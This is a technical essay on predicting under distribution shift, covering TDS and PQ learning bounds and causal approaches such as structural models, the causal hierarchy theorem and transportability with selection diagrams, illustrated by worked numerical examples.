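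Only the first of these is polynomial in both d and 1/ε. In the others, the exponent grows as ε shrinks, because a smaller error limit requires polynomials of higher degree, and the number of moments rises steeply with the degree. 100 continuous features have about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4 and about 350 billion up to degree 8. For the tree with 1,000 endpoints, k = 17 requires moments up to degree 34, and 100 yes-or-no features have more than 10²⁶ of those. These results establish how the computation needed for certification grows, but most of the algorithms are far from practical.

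The agnostic guarantees are also loose. Moment matching gives a target error of at most 32λ + ε, so a λ of 1% allows an error of 32% plus ε, and once λ exceeds about 1.6% the guarantee is no better than guessing at random. Stavropoulos later improved this to the standard guarantee of λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest source error in the class. Since opt is never larger than λ, a λ of 1% now limits the target error to 2% plus ε. He also proves that under his stricter definition, based on shift multiaccuracy, any algorithm that uses the data only through estimated averages needs time d^Ω(1/ε) for linear rules with a Gaussian source, where Ω(·) means "at least a constant times".

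### Tolerating harmless shifts

Moment matching is a very strict test of the target inputs. With 100 features, k = 2, ε = 0.1 and polynomial coefficients up to 1, the proof requires each moment to match to within about 10⁻¹⁹, so the learner might reject a target with almost no shift. Completeness permits this, but the learner is of little use if it rejects nearly every target.

Some algorithms tolerate more shift. Klivans and colleagues point out that their method for linear rules through the centre can accept any target with an isotropic log-concave distribution, even if it differs from the source. Tolerant variants of TDS learning from 2024 accept moderate shifts for other classes. Discrepancy-testing variants check only how the disagreement between one fixed predictor and the rest of the class changes from source to target, so they can ignore shifts that don't affect that predictor. This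 change in disagreement is the quantity disc_h in Stavropoulos's bound.

### Limits that apply to every TDS learner

No TDS learner can avoid an error of order λ. The proof combines the two-target argument with completeness. If the target is identical to the source and the class contains the outcome rule, the learner must accept with an error of at most ε. If we reverse all the target outcomes, the learner still accepts and outputs the same predictor, whose error is now at least 1 − ε. Since λ is 1 in this case, a guarantee of the form cλ + ε can hold only if c is at least 1 − 2ε.

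Klivans and colleagues call this a contrived case, in which any meaningful learning is hopeless. But milder changes lead to a similar result. Suppose the true threshold moves from 0.7 to 0.9, as in the earlier example, but the inputs stay uniform on [0, 1]. The learner has to accept, and its target error is about 0.2, again equal to λ. Being able to refuse doesn't help here, because a learner that refused whenever the outcome rule might have changed would always refuse.

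For some classes, certification takes too much data to be practical even when λ is 0. One is the class of monotone rules, in which changing a feature from no to yes never changes the outcome from 1 to 0. To achieve ε and δ of at most 0.1, a learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) source cases or 2^(0.04d) target inputs once d is large. With 1,000 features, 2^(0.04d) is about a trillion.

The proof compares two situations that look the same to the learner. In one, there is no shift and every outcome is 0, so the learner has to accept and predict 0 for most inputs. In the other, the target consists of 2^(0.1d) inputs picked at random from all possible inputs. The outcome is 1 for these inputs and for any input that has every feature one of them has, and 0 for all others. This rule is monotone, so the realizable case holds, but every target outcome is 1.

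A random source input includes all the yeses of a given target input with probability only (3/4)^d, so every label in the source sample is almost certainly 0. The target sample almost certainly contains no repeats, so it looks like a sample from all possible inputs. The learner therefore accepts, predicts 0, and is wrong about most of the target.

Klivans and colleagues prove the same lower bound for convex sets with a Gaussian source. Here the misleading rule gives outcome 1 inside a ball with a narrow cone reaching out to each target point. In high dimensions this shape can be convex even though the cones contain almost no source inputs. Certifying a predictor can therefore be much harder than finding one. Without any shift, known algorithms learn monotone rules and convex sets in roughly 2^√d time, far less than 2^(0.04d) when d is large.

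### Refusing single cases

A TDS learner rejects the whole target even if it could predict part of it reliably. In the threshold example, 600 of the 1,000 target inputs fell in the gap, but the learner knew the outcomes of the other 400. PQ learning, named after the letters P and Q for the two distributions, allows a learner to refuse single cases instead. The learner outputs a predictor h and a selector g, which decides for each input whether to answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the pair must satisfy two conditions:

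- The selector refuses at most a share ε of source inputs.
- The probability that a random target input gets an answer, and that the answer is wrong, is at most ε.

In the example, the selector would refuse the inputs in the gap and answer the rest. It may refuse any share of the target inputs. The error limit ε is a share of all target inputs, not just the answered ones, so with ε at 5%, a PQ learner could answer only 4% of the target inputs and get every answer wrong.

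We can easily turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner. We run it, count how many fresh target inputs its selector refuses, and reject the target if there are too many. The reverse conversion is much less obvious, because a TDS learner accepts or rejects the whole target without identifying which inputs are the problem. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that any TDS learner that works for every source distribution can be converted into a PQ learner with polynomial overhead in time and data.

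If the TDS learner accepts, the conversion is immediate, because the selector can answer every input. If instead it rejects at least 2% of the time when given m target inputs, we can compare this with how it treats m source inputs, which completeness makes it accept at least 99% of the time. As we replace the source inputs with target inputs one by one, the acceptance rate falls by at least 0.01 in total, so some single replacement must lower it by at least 0.01/m. We can test an unknown input by putting it in that position, because the learner is slightly more likely to accept if the input came from the source.

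With m = 10,000 the difference is only one in a million, so the method has to combine a great many such tests. Boosting, a standard technique for combining weak tests, would give some inputs more weight after each round. This doesn't work here, because the TDS learner might accept the reweighted target. Its predictor would then be accurate only for the reweighted target, and boosting would have no new test to add.

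Klivans, Patel and colleagues divide the input space into regions instead. They send inputs down a branching series of tests, and run the TDS learner again on the source and target inputs that reach each branch. Every input ends up in one of three kinds of region:

- In regions where the TDS learner accepts, the selector answers with that learner's predictor.
- In regions that contain almost only target inputs, the selector refuses. This costs few source inputs.
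- In regions that contain almost only source inputs, the selector gives an arbitrary answer. This causes few target errors.

### What the equivalence implies about speed

A 2021 result shows that PQ learning without assumptions about the source is hard even for linear rules, and the equivalence extends this to TDS learning. A fast TDS learner for linear rules that worked with every source distribution would give a fast way to learn intersections of about 1/ε linear rules in the ordinary setting, without any shift. As of May 2026, it was a long-standing open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for intersections of even two linear rules, and under suitable cryptographic assumptions, none exists for intersections of many. Requiring the inputs to keep some distance from the boundary makes ordinary learning of linear rules easier but doesn't remove this obstacle.

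Fast TDS learning therefore requires assumptions about the source distribution, such as the Gaussian inputs in the table, and real data rarely satisfy them exactly. The assumptions are needed for speed, since the slow learner that estimates the divergence works for linear rules with any source distribution.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues also showed that label queries can avoid the hardness. Before it sees the target, their learner can request the outcome of any input, even one that would never occur in the source. It can then learn linear rules in polynomial time for any source and target distributions.

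The method is simple when most inputs are well away from the boundary. Suppose the boundary passes through the centre and the outcomes are coded as −1 and 1. The learner draws random Gaussian inputs, queries their outcomes, multiplies each input by its outcome, and averages the results. The average points at a right angle to the boundary, towards the side with outcome 1. The learner then predicts outcomes only for inputs whose distance from the estimated boundary exceeds the possible error in the estimate. If many source inputs are close to the boundary, the learner first applies a linear transformation that moves a good share of them away from it, and repeats the procedure on the remaining inputs until almost none are left.

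With high probability, every answer this learner gives is correct, whatever the target inputs are. But it needs someone who can supply the outcome for any input. An engineer can run a simulation with any settings, but a doctor can't examine a patient with an invented combination of symptoms. The outcome rule also has to be the same in the target.

### Testable learning and Manning and Horton's claim

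Manning and Horton cite Klivans and colleagues to support the claim that no standard statistical procedure ensures predictive accuracy without training data from the new setting. If "training data" means labelled cases, most of the cited paper contradicts this claim. It contains procedures that certify a predictor's accuracy on some targets without target labels, given a known source distribution and a rule that fits both domains. The claim is still correct if "ensures" means producing an accurate predictor for every target, since a TDS learner may refuse to output one. In the realizable case, a TDS learner ensures that it seldom outputs an inaccurate predictor.

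The procedures need a sample of target inputs. In the public goods game, the researcher has only the instructions, but we can treat these as a target with a single input and apply a disagreement test. The fairness prompt and the rule about giving a share of the money both fit the two dictator games, but they can predict different contributions in the public goods game. When they do, the whole target lies in the disagreement region, and the learner should reject. This agrees with Manning and Horton's view of their example, and the test doesn't require a causal model.

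The theorem about λ is the strongest support for their claim, because it shows that an acceptance is only as reliable as the assumption that one rule fits both domains. A TDS learner never checks this assumption. In the earlier threshold example, the target outcomes follow one of four rules. The share of target inputs in the gap is the same under all four, so the learner accepts in every case, and its target errors are about 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. To exclude the last three cases, someone has to know why the outcome rule would stay the same in the target.

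## What a causal model says that data do not

With a causal model, we can state which parts of a process stay the same in the target setting and which change, and then calculate the effect on outcomes. But labelled source data and unlabelled target data usually fit several causal models that predict different target outcomes. We need other evidence to choose between them, such as an experiment or knowledge of how the system works.

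### Mechanisms and interventions

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model by four parts:

- observed variables, such as a patient's treatment and survival
- background variables, or noise, which come from outside the model
- a function for each observed variable, which computes its value from other observed variables and noise
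- a probability distribution for the noise.

The functions are the model's mechanisms. The observed variables that a function takes as input are the parents of the variable it computes. A causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its child. The definition here assumes that no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

One example is a drug that helps some patients and kills others. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to the disease. Of the resistant patients, 95% have high blood pressure, and none of the other patients do. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest. Resistant patients always survive with the drug and survive 70% of the time without it. Patients without the resistance always die with the drug and survive 30% of the time without it.

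In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. The drug looks helpful because doctors give it mostly to resistant patients.

An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a health official orders everyone to take the drug. The order replaces the doctors' rule with a constant, and now only the resistant quarter survive. If nobody took the drug, 40% would survive. Pearl writes do(x) for a value that someone imposes, to distinguish these figures from those in the records. P(survival | drug) is 0.74, but P(survival | do(drug)) is 0.25. A predictor trained on the old records would predict that treated patients survive, which would have been correct for 74% of them before the order but only 25% afterwards.

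We can calculate such effects by breaking the joint distribution into one factor for each mechanism. Write r for resistance, b for blood pressure, d for the drug and s for survival. If we treat resistance as an observed variable and the remaining noise terms are independent, then

P(r, b, d, s) = P(r) · P(b|r) · P(d|b) · P(s|r, d).

The official's order removes the factor for the drug and sets d to 1 everywhere else:

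P(r, b, s | do(d = 1)) = P(r) · P(b|r) · P(s|r, d = 1).

Adding up the cases in which the patient survives gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25. The general rule is the truncated factorization formula,

P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i, and the product leaves out the variables that someone has set to x.

Most changes are less drastic than this order. A soft intervention replaces a factor with a new one instead of removing it. If doctors started giving the drug to every patient with high blood pressure and to nobody else, we would replace P(d|b) and keep the other three factors. Overall survival would rise from 44% to 47%.

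### How much of the model a prediction needs

A full structural causal model contains more information than most predictions require. The table compares it with three less detailed descriptions of the same system and is similar to a classification in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021).

| Description | Contents | Predicts frequencies in the source | Predicts frequencies after a known change | Answers "what if" about a past case |
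|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint distribution | The probability of each combination of values | Yes | No | No |
| Causal graph | The arrows only | No | Only which variables could be affected | No |
| Graph with probabilities | The arrows, and the probability of each variable given its parents | Yes | Yes | Not usually |
| Fully specified model | The functions and the distribution of the noise | Yes | Yes | Yes |

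Predicting outcomes in a changed setting generally requires a causal Bayesian network, which is the causal graph with its probabilities. The network is enough if its variables include all common causes and we can describe the change as new probabilities for some of the factors. Richens and Everitt prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that such a network is enough to find the best decision after any known soft intervention. If its probabilities are slightly wrong, the resulting loss grows in proportion to the error. They also prove a partial converse about when good decisions across many changes require a causal model.

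Manning and Horton require a "fully specified" model. Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) uses this phrase for a model with all its functions and the distribution of its noise, the last row of the table. The functions matter for questions about particular cases. Bareinboim and colleagues compare two models of a treatment after which half of all patients recover. In the first, the treatment does nothing. In the second, it cures half of the patients and kills the other half, who would have recovered without it. Both models predict that half of patients recover whether or not they get the treatment, so even a randomized trial can't distinguish them. But if a treated patient has died, the first model implies that the patient would have died anyway, while the second implies that the treatment caused the death. Someone who only wants to predict the recovery rate at another hospital that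 assigns the treatment at random can use either model.

Hidden common causes are a more serious problem for the graph with probabilities. Suppose that X affects Y, and that an unmeasured factor affects both. In the data, Y is 1 for 25% of cases with X = 1 and for 80% of cases with X = 0. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with this graph and exactly these frequencies. Setting X to 1 in every case would make Y equal 1 in 62.5% of cases under one model and in 25% under the other. The graph and unlimited data on X and Y don't determine the effect of setting X.

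### Three explanations for the same data

Suppose we have data on a group of people in which half exercise, half sleep well, and 80% do both or neither. We want to predict who sleeps well in a second group, where we know only that 74% of people exercise. Here are three possible explanations for the higher rate of exercise.

In the first case, exercise improves sleep, and more people in the second group exercise because they live near a park. Let X be 1 for people who exercise and 0 for those who don't, and let Y be 1 for people who sleep well and 0 for those who don't. The mechanism for Y sets it equal to X for 80% of people and to 1 − X for the other 20%. The park changes only the factor P(x), so in the second group, 80% of people who exercise still sleep well, as do 20% of those who don't.

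In the second model, good sleep leads people to exercise. Exercise (X) now matches sleep (Y) for 80% of people and is the opposite for the rest, which produces exactly the same source data. But in the second group, an organizer makes 74% of people exercise and picks them without regard to how they sleep, so P(x|y) no longer depends on y. Half of the group still sleep well, whether or not they exercise.

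In the third, good sleep again leads people to exercise, but the second group lives in a quieter area where 90% of people sleep well. In this group, 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% sleep well and exercise, and 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% sleep badly and exercise, which adds up to the 74% we observe. About 97% (72/74) of the people who exercise sleep well, compared with about 69% (18/26) of those who don't exercise.

| Explanation | Sleep well, among those who exercise | Sleep well, among those who don't | Error of predicting Y = X | Error of always predicting Y = 1 |
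|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise improves sleep, and more people exercise | 80% | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Sleep affects exercise, but an organizer decides who exercises | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sleep affects exercise, and more people sleep well | 97% | 69% | 20% | 10% |

The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in all three rows. The rule that fits the source best, Y = X, is the best choice in the first row, useless in the second, and twice as bad as the alternative in the third. The first row shows covariate shift and the third shows label shift. The second is neither, because the organizer changed both the chance of good sleep given exercise and the chance of exercise given good sleep.

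If we know which explanation is right, we can calculate the target error exactly. The Ben-David bound is much less precise here. For the class of all four possible rules for predicting Y from X, half the divergence is 0.24, and λ is 0.4 in the first and third rows. Even if we knew λ, we could conclude only that the error of Y = X is at most 0.2 + 0.24 + 0.4 = 0.84, when it is actually 0.2.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

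Having only two variables makes this example especially difficult, but collecting more observational data on more variables does not solve the problem in general. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this for three layers of questions that Pearl distinguished:

1. Observation: how often do people who exercise sleep well?
2. Intervention: how many people would sleep well if everyone had to exercise?
3. Counterfactuals: would a certain person who exercised and slept badly have slept well without exercising?

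For a given true model, a higher layer collapses to a lower one if every model that gives the same answers as the true model to all lower-layer questions also gives the same answers to all higher-layer questions. If the second layer collapsed to the first, we could answer every question about interventions with any causal model that fits the observations.

The causal hierarchy theorem states that the layers almost never collapse. For a fixed set of variables with finitely many values, the models in which any collapse occurs have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models would have a collapse with probability 0. (Strictly, the measure is over classes of models that agree on all three layers.) *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a related result in which the exceptions are rare in a topological sense.

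"Almost never" allows exceptions. For example, if X is a fair coin toss and Y always copies it, experiments are enough to answer every counterfactual question. But these exceptions concern only the third layer. With two or more variables, the second layer never collapses to the first, because whatever the true model is, some other model produces exactly the same observations and predicts a different result for some intervention.

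If any of the variables are related in the data, the proof builds the other model by assuming that a single hidden factor determines all of them and that none affects another. For instance, stress might determine both who exercises and who sleeps well, in which case making people exercise would not affect their sleep.

Even when all the observed variables are independent, a causal model can include an effect that never appears in the data. Suppose half of patients take a drug, half recover, and the two are independent. Each patient could have two hidden fair coins, taking the drug if the coins match and recovering if the first shows heads. The drug would also cure patients whose coins show tails and then heads, but they never take it because their coins don't match. Giving everyone the drug would therefore raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, although in the data half of patients recover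 whether or not they take it.

Nobody can learn a causal model from observation alone without making assumptions. Enough data will reveal the joint distribution, but more than one model is compatible with it. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) counts how many there can be. In one family of models, any one of the variables is a fair coin toss, and each of the others copies a variable set before it. All the variables are therefore always equal, whichever one copies which. With ten variables there are 10⁹ such models, and they all produce the same observations. We could find the right one by setting each variable to 0 in turn and checking which others are then always 0.

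The theorem shows that at least one question about interventions remains open, but not that every question does, or that the possible answers are far apart. In the exercise example, 40% of the first group exercise and sleep well, and 10% exercise and sleep badly. Making everyone exercise would change nothing for these people. The other 50% don't exercise, and any number of them might sleep well if they did, so between 40% and 90% of the group would sleep well if everyone had to exercise.

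Second, the theorem is about inference without assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result. Many methods for learning causal graphs assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent in the data only when the graph implies it, not because two effects happen to cancel out. With this assumption, observations often reveal parts of the graph. Suppose we also record whether people live on a noisy street. If noise and exercise both affect sleep and have no common cause, they are unrelated in the whole group but related among good sleepers, since a good sleeper on a noisy street is more likely to exercise. If noise affects sleep and sleep affects exercise, noise and exercise are related in the whole group but unrelated among good sleepers. With data on only exercise and sleep, faithfulness can't determine the direction of the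 arrow, because either direction implies that the two are related.

Emadi also shows that knowing the graph reduces the missing information to a constant amount, however many variables there are, if the noise terms are independent and every combination of values has some chance of occurring. The truncated factorization formula then gives the effects of interventions.

Researchers disagree about whether this puts causal questions outside statistics. Schölkopf and colleagues write that probabilistic inference cannot fully describe causation without adding the notion of an intervention. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that ordinary probability notation is adequate for causal questions. For example, we could add a variable for the setting and write the probability of good sleep given exercise in the second group. But in either notation, we can't calculate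 this probability without outcomes from that group or an assumption that connects the two groups.

### Knowing what changed

Even with a correct model of the source, we can't predict target outcomes without knowing which mechanisms changed and what replaced them. The second and third explanations share a model, in which good sleep leads to exercise, but they give different predictions because they differ in what changed.

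Schölkopf and colleagues attribute every difference between two domains to a change in at least one mechanism, and hypothesize that small differences usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. For example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland may be at different altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both countries. To predict Swiss temperatures from Austrian data, we only have to replace the Austrian distribution of altitudes with the Swiss one.

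Once we know which mechanism changed, we can sometimes work out its replacement from the target inputs. In the first explanation, we can see directly that 74% of people exercise. In the third, the correction for label shift gives the new share of good sleepers as (0.74 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 90%. In the second, we also have to know that the organizer ignored how people sleep. If the mechanism for the outcome changes, we can't work out its replacement from the inputs. Suppose exercise does improve sleep, but the first group exercises in the morning and the second just before bedtime. A model of the first group does not include the effect of exercising late.

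The way researchers select their data can also make two domains differ. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* gives the example of estimating tumour size from scans. Discarding poor scans causes covariate shift, and the relation the model learned still holds.

A study of chest X-rays illustrates the risk of a predictor relying on a mechanism that differs between hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on images from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% of those from the other. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left and right, and the tokens often looked different at different sites. A network trained to recognize the hospital system was correct for more than 99.9% of images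 from these two systems.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Ranking the images by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from a third.

To test whether differences in pneumonia rates encouraged this, the researchers also built training sets with the same overall pneumonia rate but different rates at each hospital system. When both systems had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same systems and 0.732 at the third system. When the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the same systems and fell to 0.641 at the third. The figures for the third system are uncertain because it had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gap with unequal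 rates is too large to be due to chance. Hiding the tokens would not have solved the problem, since most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital system.

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) draw a causal graph for a case like this in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*. Each hospital department has its own equipment and its own mix of patients, so the style of an image is related to pneumonia only through the department. The graph shows that this relation may not hold when the equipment changes. But someone still has to mark which mechanisms might change, as Pearl does in his selection diagrams.

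Using a predictor can change the setting it is used in. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Their risk was lower because the hospital often sent them straight to intensive care. The original study aimed to use such a model to decide which patients to admit, but the model's predictions might have led doctors to withhold the care that kept the death rate low.

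Moving from the dictator game to the public goods game does more than change one mechanism. How much people contribute may depend on what they expect the other players to do, and the dictator game has no variable for those expectations because the partner is passive. Richens and Everitt list adding variables among the shifts that are not naturally interventions. A researcher would therefore need a model that covers both games, perhaps one that assumes people value their own and others' earnings in one game as they do in the other. If fully specified, such a model would predict contributions, but the prediction would rely on a part of the model that no dictator game can test.

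## Carrying results across settings with a partly known causal model

A causal graph can be enough to carry a result to a new setting, even if nobody knows the functions behind its arrows. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this is possible. They call a result transportable if its value in the new setting can be determined from the available data, the graph, and a list of the mechanisms that may differ between the settings. They thought researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and they wanted to replace the usual discussions of external validity, which mostly list things that could go wrong.

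### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra nodes, labelled S, that mark possible differences between source and target. An arrow from an S node to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ, either in its function or in its noise. If no S node points to a variable, we make the strong assumption that its mechanism is the same in both settings. If S nodes point to every variable, we haven't assumed that any mechanism is shared, so the source data don't help.

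Suppose researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know how well the treatment would work in New York, where people are older. Age affects recovery and also who seeks treatment, and hidden factors may affect both treatment and recovery. The only S node points to age. Write x for treatment, y for recovery and z for age group, and let P refer to Los Angeles and P\* to New York. Averaging over age groups gives

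P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P\*(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z | do(x)).

Treatment doesn't change anyone's age, so the last factor is simply P\*(z), the age mix in New York. No S node points to recovery, so people of the same age respond to treatment in the same way in both cities, and P can replace P\* in the first factor. The result is the transport formula:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z).

The first factor comes from the trial and the second from New York's population records. Suppose 70% of people in Los Angeles are under 50, compared with 40% in New York.

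| | Under 50 (from the trial) | 50 and over (from the trial) | Los Angeles overall | New York overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover with treatment | 80% | 40% | 68% | 56% |
| Recover without treatment | 50% | 30% | 44% | 38% |
| Effect of treatment | 30 points | 10 points | 24 points | 18 points |

We can calculate the New York figures without any outcomes from New York, using a model that is far from fully specified. We don't know what the hidden factors are, how people decide to seek treatment, or which patients would have recovered anyway. Infinitely many fully specified models fit this diagram and these data, and all of them predict that 56% of New Yorkers would recover with treatment. Adding a second S node that points to treatment would not change this prediction, because the trial assigned treatment at random.

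### The same data with a different diagram

The arithmetic is the same as in importance weighting, and demographers have used it for over a century. The diagram shows when this calculation is valid. Suppose the researchers recorded scores on a language test instead of age, and the table's two columns are high scorers and low scorers. Test scores don't affect recovery, but they are related to age, which does. If both cities have the same age mix and New Yorkers learn language skills at a different age, the difference in scores is irrelevant. The correct figure for New York is then 68%, the same as the unadjusted figure from Los Angeles, and reweighting by test score would wrongly give 56%.

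Pearl and Bareinboim point out that any data on treatment, score and recovery that fit this second diagram also fit the first. Choosing between 56% and 68% therefore requires knowing what the recorded variable is and why it differs between the cities.

Another formula applies if the treatment changes the recorded variable, as it might with cholesterol. Suppose that 90% of treated patients with normal cholesterol recover, compared with 40% of those with high cholesterol. Treatment lowers cholesterol to normal in 80% of trial patients but only 50% of the target's drug-takers. If the only S node points to cholesterol, and no hidden variable affects both cholesterol and who takes the drug, the recovery rates should be weighted by the share of the target's drug-takers at each cholesterol level. The predicted recovery rate is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%, down from 80% in the trial. Weighting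 by cholesterol levels in the whole target population, as the age formula does with age, would include people who never took the drug.

The main objection to the method is this dependence on the diagram. Some of the assumptions have testable consequences, since a diagram usually implies that certain variables are independent given others. But no source data can show that a mechanism is the same somewhere else. If only 20% of older New Yorkers would recover with treatment, instead of 40%, the overall rate would be 44% instead of 56%, but the trial data and the population records would be the same.

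Pearl and Bareinboim concede that a selection diagram takes more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph, because it makes claims about two populations. They argue that any justified transfer of findings needs such knowledge, and that a diagram at least lets other researchers see and dispute the assumptions. This is a good reason to draw the diagram, but the resulting prediction is still no more certain than the assumption that the unmarked mechanisms are the same in both populations.

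### Relearning only the part that changed

Pearl gives a simple example of how marks can reduce the data needed from the target. Three variables form a chain, X → Y → Z, and only the mechanism for Y differs between the settings. The target distribution is then

P\*(x, y, z) = P(x) · P\*(y | x) · P(z | y).

The first and last factors carry over from the source, so only the middle one has to be relearned, and nobody has to measure Z in the target.

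For example, let X be whether a machine is worn, Y whether it overheats and Z whether its alarm sounds. In the first factory, 20% of machines are worn. Worn machines overheat 90% of the time and other machines 10% of the time. The alarm sounds for 95% of machines that overheat and 5% of those that don't. In a second factory, worn machines overheat only 50% of the time, and everything else is the same. Engineers there have recorded wear and overheating, but the alarms are not installed yet.

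We can still predict how often the alarm will sound for a worn machine. The rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% in the first factory, and we predict 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 50% in the second, the target, where nobody has observed this outcome. Pearl instead asks how likely a machine is to be worn when its alarm sounds. That probability is about 61% in the first factory and 47% in the second. Calculating it requires target data on wear, the quantity being predicted, so we avoid measuring Z but still need outcome data from the target.

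A prediction can also combine parts from several sources. Pearl describes two experiments, neither of which is enough on its own to find the effect of X on Y in the target. One gives the effect of X on an intermediate variable W, and the other gives the distribution of Y given W when X is set. If each part is the same in the target as in its experiment, multiplying them and summing over the values of W gives the effect of X on Y in the target.

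### What the algorithm decides

For larger diagrams, we can derive transport formulas with the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Each rule applies when the graph implies a certain independence. We try to rewrite the expression so that no term contains both a do-operator and an S variable. If we succeed, the result is a transport formula. We can estimate the terms without S from the source experiments, because they are the same in both settings, and the terms without a do-operator from observations of the target, because they describe what happens when nobody intervenes.

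We might fail to find a derivation even when one exists. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) proved that a causal effect is transportable if and only if the selection diagram does not contain a certain kind of subgraph. Their algorithm returns a correct formula whenever one exists and otherwise shows that none exists. An earlier, simpler procedure missed some transportable effects.

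An effect is not transportable if two models fit the diagram and all the data but imply different values for the effect in the target. Suppose an S node points to recovery, and a hidden factor may affect both treatment and recovery. In the target, half of patients choose the treatment. Of these, 60% recover, compared with 40% of the others. In one model, the treatment causes the whole difference, so 60% would recover if everyone took it. In the other, the treatment has no effect in the target and healthier people choose it, so only 50% would recover if everyone took it. A trial in the source can't show which model is right, because the mechanism for recovery may differ between the two settings.

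This verdict depends on what the researcher assumes. The theory allows the functions to take any form, so Pearl and Bareinboim describe it as a worst-case analysis. Stronger assumptions, such as that effects add up, can make more results transportable. The theory also generally allows observational data from the target, which may include outcomes. For predicting without target outcomes, the only useful formulas are those like the one for age, which use only inputs from the target.

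### The worst case when the answer is not fixed

The source data and selection diagram may limit a predictor's target error even when they don't determine it. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) look for the largest target error among all causal models that fit the data and diagram, a problem they call partial transportability. If the diagram is right, the true error cannot exceed this maximum.

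One of their experiments uses images of handwritten digits, coloured red or green. The label is 1 for digits of five or more and 0 for the rest, with some mistakes. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of images in one source and 80% in the other, and the only mechanism that may change in the target is the one that chooses a colour given the label. For a predictor h, the target error is

ε_T(h) = Σ P(y) · P\*(c | y) · P(h is wrong | y, c),

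where the sum runs over labels y and colours c. The source data supply everything except P\*(c | y). For each label, the error is a weighted average over the two colours, so it is largest when every image with that label has the colour on which h makes more mistakes. A predictor that relies only on colour is wrong on 10% and 20% of the source images, but its worst-case target error is 100%, because the colours could be reversed.

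A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the two sources had a worst-case error of about 95%. Two methods designed to resist changes between domains had worst-case errors of 90% and 65%, both worse than random guessing. A classifier trained on greyscale images had a worst-case error of 25%.

Hidden causes make the maximum harder to find. In another example, X and Y are each 0 or 1, X may affect Y, and a hidden factor may affect both. The target has the same mechanism for Y as the first source and the same mechanism for X as the second. A predictor that outputs the opposite of X is wrong about 10% of the time in the first source and 5% in the second.

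However complicated the hidden factor is, Y can respond to X in only four ways: it is always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. Every case therefore belongs to one of eight types, defined by its value of X and its response. The shared mechanism for X fixes the percentage of target cases with X = 1. The shared mechanism for Y makes each response as common in the target as in the first source. Finding the largest possible error is then a linear programming problem whose unknowns are the percentages of cases of each type. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the same approach gives the exact maximum for any selection diagram whose variables have finitely many values.

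The number of types grows very quickly with the number of variables, so the paper also represents each mechanism by a neural network. Networks for shared mechanisms have the same parameters, and training makes the source networks reproduce the source data. The Neural-TR algorithm then adjusts the remaining parameters to make the predictor's target error as large as possible. It saves work by first estimating any transportable parts directly from the source data.

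A second algorithm, Causal Robust Optimization, uses this search to train better predictors. It finds a target where the current predictor does badly, generates data from that target, retrains the predictor to do well on all the data generated so far, and repeats. On the coloured digits, the first generated dataset linked colour closely to the label, so the next predictor relied on colour and had a worst-case error near 100%. The second dataset reversed the link, and the next predictor ignored colour and reached a worst-case error of about 25%, the best possible. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the other methods is uneven, because only their method had the diagram.

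A bigger concern is whether the search finds the true maximum. If it stops early, the reported number is too low to be a guarantee. This seems to have happened in the example with X and Y, where the paper reports a worst case of 18%. In the first source, 72% of cases have X = 1 and Y = 0, 18% have X = 0 and Y = 1, and about 5% have each of the other combinations. These data fit a model in which X has no effect on Y, and Y is always 1 for 23% of cases and always 0 for the rest. In the second source, and therefore in the target, X is 1 for 14% of cases. The hidden factor could make Y = 1 in all of these cases, and both variables could be 0 in another 77%. The predictor would then be wrong 91% of the time.

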